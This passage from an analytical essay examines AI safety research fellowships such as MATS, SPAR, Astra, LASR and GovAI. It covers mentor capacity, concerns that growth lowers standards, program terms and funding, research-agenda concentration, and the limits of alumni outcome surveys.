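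In winter 2023–24, money limited MATS more than the number of mentors did, and it could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted. It compared what one more fellow would be worth to each mentor, so an experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a newcomer got a first. A year later, some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS moved places to other mentors and used its waiting list, but still finished with 77 fellows instead of 80. A particular mentor's hours are hard to replace at short notice, even with many volunteers.

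### How many fellows a group of mentors can supervise

The size of a cohort depends on how many mentors there are, how many hours each can give and how many hours each fellow needs:

cohort size = mentors × (hours per mentor per week ÷ mentor hours per fellow per week)

Suppose a program has 40 mentors who can each give six hours a week, the middle of the 2 to 10 hours that SPAR expects of its mentors.

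| Arrangement | Mentor hours per fellow per week | Fellows per mentor | Cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum MATS promises | 1 | 6 | 240 |
| What the median MATS fellow reported in winter 2023–24 | 2 | 3 | 120 |
| What the average fellow reported | 3 | 2 | 80 |
| Two hours, and a research manager saves each mentor 24 minutes a week | About 1.9 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Two hours, and a research manager saves 30 minutes per fellow | 1.5 | 4 | 160 |
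| Two fellows share a project that takes three hours | 1.5 | 4 | 160 |
| Two hours, half of them from a doctoral student or postdoc | 1 | 6 | 240 |

In MATS's survey, the median mentor gained four productive hours over ten weeks from research management, or 24 minutes a week. That would make room for only eight more fellows across the program. To reach 160 fellows, research managers would have to save each mentor two hours a week, five times as much. Research managers can still be useful in other ways, such as noticing problems that fellows hide from their mentors, but this survey suggests they do little to increase the number of fellows.

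Team supervision can help more, depending on who is in the team. Two fellows on one project can share a meeting, so the mentor explains things once. A doctoral student can take over much of the weekly help, but the larger cohort in the last row needs 240 hours a week from people in that role. Two senior mentors who both attend every meeting use twice as many hours, which reduces capacity, although the fellow gets a second opinion.

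MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, with 38 mentors and 77 fellows, was close to the three-hour row. MATS has since grown by recruiting many more mentors, who each need to give less time. If every fellow takes two hours of a mentor's time a week, mentors each gave about five and a half hours a week in winter 2023–24 and needed to give about two and a half in summer 2026.

Extensions also use up mentors' time. If three quarters of fellows stay on and each still takes an hour a week, a mentor who gave three fellows two hours a week each has, on average, less than four of those six hours left when the next cohort arrives. That is enough for one new fellow but not two. A program with long extensions therefore needs new mentors for almost every cohort, even if the old ones are happy to continue.

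### Attempts to need fewer mentors

After its first summer, PIBBSS considered replacing some of the mentors' time with help from staff, other fellows and junior AI researchers. In 2023 it let a handful of its 18 fellows work without a mentor. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić allowed this only when they were excited about the research direction and had good evidence that the fellow could work independently. They later judged that the arrangement had "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors.

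Most PIBBSS fellows that year were late-stage doctoral students or postdocs, so this is weak evidence for programs that take beginners. People who can choose a good question and pursue it alone need a program least. A fellow without a mentor also leaves without the reference that employers value most. MATS has generally not accepted fellows without mentors because it believes newcomers need mentors' knowledge. It lets people apply with their own research proposal, but warns that this route is likely to be more selective.

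Other fellows can provide some of the guidance that mentors don't. One MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 had a mentor who knew the project only in outline, but got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. This depends on having a more experienced fellow in the program, but AI Safety Camp's early participants often had only one another for guidance.

Former fellows can also become mentors. SPAR lists alumni of the MATS, GovAI and Astra fellowships as suitable mentors and gives guidance to first-time supervisors. According to an older SPAR page, people still at MATS could mentor if the project was close to their own research, while staff at AI labs could propose any safety project.

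If one in ten fellows from a cohort of 120 later mentored three people each, they would eventually create 36 new places. But recent alumni have little experience of choosing research questions, and their recommendations probably count for less with employers. SPAR accepted about 300 people in a batch in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants' research has much less impact on average than that of MATS fellows. But SPAR's participants are also part-time and receive no stipend, so such a difference would not show that less experienced mentors caused it.

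### Does growth lower standards?

Some people in the field think the programs should not grow quickly even if they can find mentors. An influential 2022 memo argued that building a mass movement around AI safety would dilute the field's quality. The reasoning is that newcomers learn a small field's standards through close contact with experienced people, so if they arrive faster than those people can teach them, many will repeat shallow ideas or simply adopt their mentors' opinions.

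Kidd replied for MATS in May 2023 with *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, which called the concerns "real and important". His answer to the worry about dilution was almost entirely about deference.

Kidd said MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without assuming the mentors are right. Fellows had to justify their projects in a research plan. They could also change mentors, and several had. Fellows spent far more time with one another than with their mentors, and MATS mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups so that people with different views would argue.

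One reader replied that the two worries conflict. Beginners who learn mainly from other beginners may defer too little to people who know more, which is itself a cause of dilution. This is a good objection, because time with peers was one of MATS's main safeguards against deference, and arguments among peers are useful only if some of the participants know the subject well.

Kidd also answered a third objection, that the program would train people who then make AI more powerful. He argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10 percent were undergraduates. MATS also made itself less attractive than industry programs by paying less than an internship there and asking applicants hard questions about AI safety. Kidd added that one more safety researcher was worth 5 to 10 more people working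 on AI capabilities, partly because most of them worked on things like image generation. This reason is weak for MATS fellows, because those who leave safety could well join a frontier lab and work on its most capable models.

MATS has grown a lot since then, and mentors' ratings offer one test of dilution. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) compares four cohorts on a ten-point scale that combines technical skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims:

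| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Early 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

These ratings show no decline, but they aren't a strict test. The mentors picked the fellows themselves, and different mentors may use the scale differently. MATS also found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the four scores. A fellow who runs experiments well may therefore get a high score for knowledge of AI safety too.

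By late 2025 Kidd had become less worried about dilution. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that later programs and funders can keep their standards high even if many more people enter the field, and that having more researchers would probably do more good even if their average quality fell. A commenter replied that people who fail to get in will push the field to lower its standards, as has happened at elite universities. Kidd had not felt much of this pressure at MATS.

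The critic also thought the median MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts, and that by the end of the program half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect. He said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had "consistently increased", and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. But MATS's own ratings fell slightly in summer 2025. The low acceptance rate is also a weak reply, because the critic worried that MATS now attracts many people who mainly want a well-paid job in machine learning.

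The critic's figure of half seems too high. Someone who knew both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts thought most of the 2025 fellows were very concerned about the risk. They also thought that average quality had fallen slightly since 2023, but that the 2023 cohort had more very weak people.

Kidd and the critic agreed that many mentors now look for skill at running experiments and care less about whether fellows know the wider arguments about AI risk. Kidd thinks this is right, partly because judgment about research can be learned on the job. If so, the field's technical standards have probably held up, while fellows may now depend more on their mentors' views about which research matters.

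Some of the safeguards against deference have also weakened. In his reply, Kidd cited discussion groups as one safeguard, but MATS has since made them optional. By late 2025 he said that strategy workshops and reading groups had generally drawn little interest.

Fellows also have a practical reason to accept a mentor's research question, because they need something to show employers within a few months. One mentor at a recent MATS poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. For the next cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

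## The spread of in-person fellowships after 2023

Most of the fellowships that opened or grew after 2023 also allow about three months for a piece of research, which puts fellows under the same pressure to produce results. Several organizations now run fellowships in London, Berkeley, Washington, or Cambridge (in England or Massachusetts), and nearly all of them want fellows to attend in person.

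### The programs and their terms

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses many AI safety organizations, started the Astra Fellowship in January 2024. Constellation planned for around 20 people to work there for 12 weeks with experienced advisers. Astra now lasts five months and offers $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month in computing for fellows who run experiments. A fellow who runs experiments can therefore cost about $117,000 over five months, before staff and office space.

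LASR Labs, once called AI Safety Hub Labs, puts fellows in teams of three or four instead of giving them individual projects. Each team writes one paper with a supervisor. In the first week, fellows study and criticize several possible projects, which gives them some practice at judging research questions, and then say which they prefer. The teams then have 12 weeks to write and submit their papers. LASR Labs argues that a full-time team can be more rigorous than one person, but an employer can't easily tell from a paper by four newcomers who had the ideas. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half the papers from the spring 2025 cohort.

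GovAI's fellowships are about policy. GovAI shows 36 fellows in London for winter 2026, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows 16 in Washington. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a fellowship that people can do in Washington or mostly from home. ERA and Pivotal grew out of the Cambridge and Swiss summer programs, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) offers something similar in Massachusetts. By late 2026 the terms looked like this, with two part-time online programs for comparison:

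| Program | Running by | Place | Length | Cohort | Stipend | Intended participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 2024 | Berkeley | 5 months | About 20 at first | $8,400 a month | People moving into full-time safety work or founding organizations |
| LASR Labs | 2025 | London | 13 weeks | Teams of 3 or 4 | £15,000 | People who want a job on a technical safety team within a year |
| Pivotal | 2024 | London | 9 weeks | About 25 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Any adult, including first-year undergraduates |
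| ERA | 2023 | Cambridge, England | 10 weeks | 24 in 2022, as CERI | A stipend, meals and transport | Any career stage, with technical or other expertise |
| CBAI | 2026 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | 10 weeks | – | $8,000 | New AI safety researchers |
| GovAI | 2026 | London and Washington | 3 months | 36 in London, 16 in Washington | £12,000 in London | Newcomers and experienced professionals in policy |
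| IAPS | 2026 | Washington, or remote after two weeks | 12 weeks | – | $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows | People with policy or technical backgrounds, at any level |
| SPAR | 2025 | Online | About 3 months, part-time | About 300 | None | People seeking their first research result |
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | Online | About 3 months, part-time | Teams under a research lead | None | People who want to try research alongside a job or degree |

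SPAR and AI Safety Camp are easier to get into and easier to combine with other commitments. The 2026 guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that someone who applied to three to five SPAR projects in fall 2025 had about a 20 percent chance of a place, compared with about 5 percent at MATS for summer 2026. It advises people to get a first strong result in a part-time program, and to expect that this may take several attempts.

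These programs have had less secure support. AI Safety Camp's organizers once warned in a post, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, that they might have to stop. A former participant replied that MATS and similar programs were "still way too tiny" to meet the field's needs, and that the camp's newer structure, with a research lead for each team, might be able to grow. The camp continued and was taking applications for its next teams in November 2026.

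### Why organizers wanted shared offices

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its office in September 2023. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith of MATS were on its six-person founding team. LISA's early tenants included the MATS extension, the ARENA bootcamp, BlueDot Impact and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Pivotal and LASR later moved in.

A shared office like LISA's makes it much easier to start a new fellowship. The organizers can pay for desks instead of finding a building, and their fellows get meals, meeting rooms and talks by outside researchers. LISA's founders also offered help with immigration and housing. They planned to let small groups receive grants through LISA, so a new organization would not have to set up its own legal structure first.

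They chose London partly because the major AI companies had offices there and the British government had just set up an AI safety institute. They also thought many capable people were unwilling or unable to move to the San Francisco Bay Area because of visas, partners or family. MATS sent fellows to London partly because Britain's immigration rules for researchers were more favorable than America's.

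LISA's founders argued that researchers are less productive alone. Someone in a shared office can ask a neighbor for help installing software, or have a colleague critique their latest idea for ten minutes. The founders gave no measurements of the effect. MATS reports that its extension fellows at LISA in 2024 took part in a weekly series of short talks, heard from organizations such as Apollo, and visited Google DeepMind's London office to pitch their projects to its safety researchers. Remote fellows could have given talks online, but they would probably have met fewer people by chance.

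Constellation, which has more than 300 visitors a week, makes a similar argument on a larger scale. Its best example comes from Astra's first cohort, in which Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI could develop. They then co-founded the AI Futures Project, and both now mentor at Astra. However, they met Kokotajlo through the fellowship, and a remote program could have introduced them too.

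The best evidence is still the survey of the 2022 summer programs, in which a week or two together seemed to produce most of the extra contacts that in-person fellows made. That supports a design like that of IAPS, whose fellows all spent the first two weeks of June 2026 in Washington and could then go home and meet their mentors online, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans. MARS, a part-time program, begins with a single week in person. Three months in one office may still help with daily research problems, but nobody seems to have compared similar fellows with and without this help.

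Requiring people to move also deters some candidates, who are then missing from surveys of fellows. *tilmanr's Shortform* argues that even a large expansion of MATS and Astra would miss many capable people, because some don't want to relocate or give up a secure income and others assume that the programs are meant for somebody else. tilmanr suggests programs in more places, including ways for people outside the main cities to do SPAR together. LISA's founders had accepted much the same argument when they opened a second hub for people who would not go to California, and it applies equally to people who cannot go to London.

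### Money, applicants and a format that is easy to copy

The programs needed grants for stipends as well as shared offices. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* lists £230,010, which would pay about 20 people at LASR's summer 2026 rate, with nothing left for food, travel or staff. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was also the main funder of ERA and MATS. Several programs that compete for fellows therefore depend on the same foundation, so a change in its priorities could affect all of them at once.

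Stipends have risen so far. Pivotal paid £5,000 in early 2025 and £6,000 or £8,000 in summer 2026. LASR raised its stipend from £11,000 to £15,000 between its summer 2026 and winter 2027 cohorts. LASR now pays about £1,150 a week, and Pivotal pays between £670 and £890. GovAI pays about £1,000 a week, according to After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*. Pivotal also gives fellows from outside London £2,000 towards housing, which narrows the gap. The programs may be raising pay to compete with one another, though London's high living costs are enough to explain the increases.

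There were plenty of applicants for the new places. CERI already had far more applicants than places in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the demand, though people often credit it. Interest clearly rose after its release, since MATS's acceptance rate fell sharply over the next three years even though it took three times as many fellows. ChatGPT presumably helped by making the subject familiar, but the programs were also becoming better known, and anyone who applied to several was counted by each one.

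Organizers also had a working model to imitate in MATS. Pivotal used to choose its fellows first and then look for mentors. In 2025 it switched to a "mentor-first approach", in which people apply to named researchers who have already thought about which projects would be useful. MATS had used this arrangement since 2022. Like MATS, Pivotal also has research managers and extensions. Organizers can copy all of these features without being experts themselves.

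The format is easy to copy, so programs with different aims can adopt it. Algoverse, for instance, charges tuition for its main research program, though its AI safety fellowship is free. In the comments on the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a newcomer to the field put the fee at about $3,000 and compared the paid program to the college admissions industry. Algoverse's founder replied that the program gives a chance to students who have no access to a university laboratory, and that poorer students can get financial aid. Both may be right. It is hard for a newcomer to judge a program from its description because nearly all programs promise a mentor, a project and a possible publication.

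### Dividing the ground and competing for it

The programs differ most in subject. LASR takes only technical projects, and recent ones have covered topics such as whether a model can detect that someone is testing it. GovAI and IAPS cover policy. Pivotal and ERA take both technical and policy projects, and Pivotal also has projects on AI and biology. PIBBSS looks for scholars from other fields, while the Iliad Fellowship recruits people strong in mathematics.

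The fellowships differ less in the kind of work they prepare people for. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that nearly all entry programs are for researchers, even though most people in the field agree that other careers are more neglected. Some newer programs partly address this criticism. Fellows in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* choose their own research project. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for other kinds of work, and partner organizations, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, propose many of its projects. IAPS fellows have briefed officials, written opinion articles and organized an international conference for 200 people.

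Astra's strategy and governance stream has a similar purpose. Constellation says that the organizations it hosts want people who can think about the whole field and act without much direction, and that graduates of established programs often lack these skills. It therefore recruits some people who have already done a fellowship. It names MATS alumni as suitable junior applicants, and ERA and Pivotal as examples of the experience it wants from mid-career applicants. Applicants who have worked in the field for several years may take part without a mentor.

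As a result, a rough order has developed in which a person might do SPAR, then Pivotal or ERA, then Astra. This can be a sensible way to build experience, but it also means some places at later programs go to people whom earlier ones have already helped. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that the median fellow in a full-time technical program already has a first-author paper at a top conference or the equivalent. However, Pivotal and LASR both say they have taken undergraduates, and most of the full-time programs say they are open to people without experience in AI safety.

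Location only partly distinguishes the programs. Washington is the obvious place for American policy work and Berkeley for working alongside Redwood Research, but LASR, Pivotal, GovAI and MATS all have fellows in London. PIBBSS chose Cape Town for its first winter cohort, but the other main in-person programs are in Britain and the United States, so people elsewhere have few options close to home. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists Aditya Mehta, who is trying to make Singapore the world's third AI safety hub.

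Overlapping dates make the competition worse. LASR, GovAI, ERA and MATS all have cohorts starting between 11 and 19 January 2027, so nobody can do more than one that winter. Applications for three of the four closed on successive Sundays in September, according to Larkin and LASR. GovAI planned to announce its decisions in October and LASR in November, so someone who applied to both might have had to accept or refuse GovAI's offer before hearing from LASR.

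Some mentors work with more than one program. Julian Stastny of Redwood Research is on the mentor lists of both Astra and Pivotal, and Stefan Heimersheim, who studies the inner workings of AI models, has supervised for both LASR and Pivotal. Three staff members at IAPS, which has its own fellowship, mentor at Astra. A new program therefore does not necessarily add supervisors, since shared mentors may give it hours they would otherwise have given to another program.

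The field is small enough that the same people keep reappearing. Ashwin Acharya, who supervised Lennart Heim's work on computing power in 2021, is now an Astra mentor. Oscar Delaney and Hanna Pálya were the two fellows who studied synthetic DNA at Cambridge in 2022. Delaney now works at IAPS and has mentored at Pivotal, and Pálya was a GovAI fellow in winter 2026. This overlap helps programs find mentors they trust, but the mentors have often learned from one another.

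### Do fellowships concentrate newcomers on a few agendas?

Fellows usually choose from projects that mentors offer, so mentors' preferences could determine what the next group of researchers knows. Pranjal Garg became interested in this while applying for jobs in AI safety and reading many project descriptions. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg treats each project as a bet on a line of research. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, then labeled each one with its research themes to see where the field was placing its bets.

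Counting listed projects is a good way to study what newcomers can choose from, but it doesn't measure how many fellows work on each topic. If each listing counts once, a part-time SPAR project has as much weight as a MATS stream with several full-time fellows. The four lists also leave out GovAI and IAPS, so they tend to understate how many fellows work on policy, and they leave out PIBBSS, which exists to bring in unusual ideas.

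The labels can also hide differences. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now prefers to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure its progress by experiment. A fellow could learn quite different things from the team before and after this change, but the work would count as interpretability in both cases.

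Interpretability accounted for about half of the talks at MATS's March 2024 symposium and under a fifth of its mentors the following winter. Talks and mentors are different measures, but the drop is large and suggests that a program can correct an imbalance between subjects within a year if its organizers notice it and have enough good mentors in other subjects.

Recent lists of research topics are also fairly broad. Pivotal's seventh cohort could work on interpretability, cooperation between AI systems, tests of whether models obey the law, the strategies of middle-sized countries and the risks of AI in biology. MATS has a theory track for people who doubt that experiments on today's models will settle the hardest questions. It describes the track as a bet that mathematical and philosophical work will still matter when AI is much more capable. LISA's founders, like SERI before them, wanted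 to support a variety of approaches in case some failed.

Fellows vary less in how they work. The roadmap's author estimates that over 80 percent of full-time technical AI safety researchers run experiments, and that most fellowship teams do the same. This may be partly because fellows need results within three months, but the funders' move towards applied research, which Kidd noted in *Why I Funded PIBBSS*, also matters. It is reasonable to advise one fellow to learn the methods that employers use and experienced people can teach. But if every program follows that advice, very few people will be ready to pursue a different approach if the current one fails.

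The mentors also come from a small number of organizations. Redwood Research employs five of the 11 mentors on Astra's list for experimental work, and Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 34 on Astra's list for strategy and governance. Grantmakers see many proposals and probably know which problems nobody is working on, so they have something useful to teach. But Coefficient Giving also funds much of the field, and a fellow who learns strategy from its staff may later ask the same people for a grant. That gives fellows a reason to agree with them, even when the list of topics looks varied.

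## What alumni surveys report, 2024 to 2026

In early to mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they had done since the program. Seventy-two people answered, or 46 percent, which implies about 157 alumni. MATS published the results later that year in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. The survey is now old, but MATS explained it in much more detail than the figures it has advertised since.

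### What the 2024 respondents reported

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Current work | 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on AI capabilities |
| Job applications since MATS | 54% had got past the first round for at least one job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer |
| Publications during or since MATS | 68% had published alignment research, most commonly a LessWrong post (45%) |
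| MATS's effect on those publications | 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, 10% said it came out more than six months sooner, 14% said one to six months sooner, and 8% said its quality was much higher |
| Contacts made through MATS | 63% met a research collaborator, 54% met a mentor or adviser, and 15% made none of the listed kinds of contact |
| Support that would help now | 46% wanted more contact with possible collaborators, and 39% wanted job recommendations |

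MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents worked on alignment. That figure combines about 35 people who had a job or internship with 21 who worked independently, a much less secure position. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

Only one of the 72 alumni reported working on capabilities. MATS first reported five people, or 7 percent, but two of them had finished the program too late to be included in the report and two had answered the survey too late. MATS told a reader that alumni on safety teams at the large AI companies generally chose the alignment category. Respondents classified their own jobs, and one person who chose capabilities described the work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". In MATS's longer-term career data,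 eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80 percent work on safety, about 10 percent work on capabilities, a far larger share than in the survey.

The survey is a poor guide to how hard it was to find a job, because MATS did not ask for details from people who had failed in every first round. About 39 people had got past a first round, and at most about 25 of the 72 reported accepting an offer this way. Among those who described their applications, 8 percent said MATS had not helped. Almost half said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38 percent said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize.

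The answers about publications are also hard to interpret. Someone who says a paper "possibly" would not have happened without MATS only means that they can't rule it out. The gains in speed and quality look modest by comparison, but respondents who thought the work wouldn't have existed without MATS had no reason to say that MATS sped it up.

Eighty-two percent of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said the same of mentorship. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

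MATS also asked whether the program had made anything worse, and many respondents said no. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another had slightly strained relations with a doctoral supervisor. A third left feeling out of place in the field and became less involved, though they did not blame MATS alone. Alumni with experiences like that are probably less likely than most to answer a survey from MATS.

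### How far the missing answers could move the result

The 78 percent figure describes only the people who answered. The share of all alumni working on alignment also depends on the other 54 percent:

share of all alumni = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × share of non-respondents

| Share of non-respondents working on alignment | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| Half | 63% |
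| The same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely, because people who had left the field had less reason to answer and some researchers with good jobs were probably too busy. If half of the non-respondents worked on alignment, the true figure was 63 percent, still a high share for a field with so few jobs. The range is 22 to 76 percent for alumni with a job or internship in alignment or control, and 31 to 85 percent for those who had published.

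MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. If it contacted all of the roughly 446 people who had taken part by then, about 28 percent responded, so non-response could distort these results even more. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

The 2025 employment figures are not usable. MATS's summary reports that 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents work at AI safety organizations, while its table shows 83 to 100 percent for each cohort. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one recent group as working at a frontier lab.

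The publication figures are easier to believe. Of the 43 respondents from the summer 2023 to summer 2024 cohorts, about 79 percent had published something since MATS and 47 percent had a paper at a top conference. Only 36 percent of the 33 respondents from summer 2025 had published anything, but they had just finished the main program, and a survey at that point misses much of what fellows eventually produce.

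### The figures MATS advertises now

In 2024 MATS told a reader that it was separately researching where each of its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Its later employment figures probably come from that research, although its announcements don't describe a method. Looking people up avoids most of the non-response problem, but someone still has to decide which jobs count as AI safety.

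| | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows to date | 446 | 527 | 631 |
| Share working in AI safety or security | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | 75% of those from before 2026 |
| Papers with a fellow as coauthor | More than 150 | More than 200 | More than 215 |
| Citations | More than 7,400 | More than 12,300 | More than 17,000 |

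MATS has not always made clear whom the 80 percent figure covers. It applied the figure to "alumni" in a call for summer 2026 applicants, but limited it to people who had graduated before 2025 in a mailing-list notice from the same period (MATS, 2025). It repeated the narrower version when advertising the autumn 2026 cohort. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that 80 percent of all 446 fellows had found permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some were independent researchers with grants.

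The two cohorts that finished the main program in 2025 had 77 and 98 fellows, so perhaps 270 to 300 people graduated earlier. Eighty percent of that earlier group is about 215 to 240 people, while 80 percent of 446 is 357. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable because many are still in a MATS extension, but the 80 percent figure then doesn't apply to all alumni.

By late 2026 MATS was including the 2025 graduates in its count, and the share of alumni working in AI safety had fallen to 75 percent. If 80 percent of the older alumni were still in the field, about two thirds of the 2025 graduates were. Some of the other 2025 graduates may have gone back to a degree or not yet found a job. The share may also have fallen because some older alumni left the field.

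The research figures count any paper a fellow coauthored, so mentors and other colleagues share the credit. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the number of papers grew by about 43 percent and citations by about 130 percent. Much of the increase in citations must therefore come from older papers that other researchers kept citing. MATS's h-index rose from 37 to 59, meaning 59 papers have at least 59 citations each. The h-index is a better sign of breadth than total citations, because one or two famous papers can't produce a high one. None of these figures is directly comparable with the 68 percent in the 2024 survey, which included forum posts.

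### Apollo Research and other new organizations

MATS also reports that about 10 percent of alumni have co-founded an initiative, but its definition varies. In some announcements, MATS counts "active AI safety startups" and limits the figure to people who graduated before 2025. Elsewhere, it counts "AI safety organizations or research teams" and reports more than 30. The difference matters because a research team inside an existing institution is a much smaller undertaking than a new company.

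Apollo Research is the strongest example. According to MATS, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a fellow under Evan Hubinger in winter 2022–23. Less than a year after that cohort began, Apollo was an early tenant of the LISA office in London. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and a respondent to the 2024 survey wrote much the same.

Hobbhahn knows better than almost anyone how Apollo came about, but he later became a MATS mentor, and MATS uses the quotation in its advertising. He doesn't say in it what MATS provided. Kidd counts Hobbhahn among a few exceptional people for whom MATS's main job is "to get out of their way". Both may be right, since a program can give a founder time and contacts without teaching him much. But someone that capable would probably have done something useful in AI safety anyway, so MATS's counterfactual effect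 is the difference between Apollo and whatever Hobbhahn would have done instead, which nobody can measure.

Among other founders in the 2024 survey, one from Cadenza Labs thought that probably no version of the organization would have existed without MATS. The respondent from Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, found the question "very hard" and thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

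Two programs can also take credit for the same organization. MATS lists Simplex as co-founded by its alumni, and PIBBSS had supported Simplex's founder Adam Shai as an affiliate. Both programs may have helped, but adding up their lists counts Simplex twice.

### Outcomes at other programs

There is less information about other programs. PIBBSS's organizers published their own judgments of the 2022 cohort, and LASR Labs reports how many papers a conference accepted, but these are not employment rates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, concludes that little is known about how many fellows from technical programs go on to careers in AI safety.

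The widest comparison is Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine programs. The programs include MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS and IAPS, but not LASR or Astra. Clay found that about 80 percent of alumni worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, but did not give a rate for each program. Clay produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment about what counted as AI safety, and asks readers to treat it as rough.

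Clay's sample may also overrepresent people who stayed in the field. It includes only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to do so. Clay thinks it covers between a third and a half of all alumni. One commenter noted that Clay had found only 218 MATS alumni when MATS counted 446, and suspected that many of the missing people no longer worked in AI safety. If none of the alumni missing from Clay's sample did, the true share would be between 27 and 40 percent. That assumption is as unrealistic as the worst case for the MATS survey, but the possible bias means that Clay's figure does not strongly confirm MATS's own.

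*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also gives reasons to doubt that the 80 percent figure holds for every program. MATS is prestigious, and programs that are short, remote or open to less committed people may keep a smaller share of their fellows in the field.

### Going from one fellowship to the next

Clay's data are more useful on how many people do several fellowships:

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship afterwards |
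|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Of the fellows, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Only 13 were in both the "before" and "afterwards" groups, so long chains of fellowships seem to be rare. ERA fellows were the most likely to do another, which fits with ERA being an earlier step for many people. MATS's strongest links were with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, so many of those who moved between programs were probably progressing to a more demanding one.

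The true rate is probably higher. Clay notes that people are less likely to list the less competitive programs on LinkedIn, and the profiles include current fellows, who have not had time to do another fellowship. A commenter who had looked separately at people returning to the same program found that, on average, about 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows do another fellowship afterwards. One commenter disagreed, comparing this to students doing internships at several companies before they graduate. The comparison is fair for fellows who learn a new subject each time, but less so for those who are already qualified for a job and need an income. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the funding and would be better served by a grant, but nobody seems to have asked them.

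Some people in the field blame a lack of jobs. In the comments on *Stop applying and get to work*, one reader argued that more training would not solve the problem because there isn't enough money for senior positions. Another pointed out that many people can't afford to give up paid work for "unstable short fellowships".

Kidd gave a different explanation on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that the best people can always find jobs and many organizations have money to hire, but most applicants do not meet the organizations' standards. Managers at some AI companies already supervise 10 to 20 people each, so they want recruits who can soon lead projects or manage others. He thinks this is why many people who retrain to a moderate level still do not get hired. If he is right, a second short fellowship will help those who come away with better research or a stronger reference, but it cannot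 replace years of experience.

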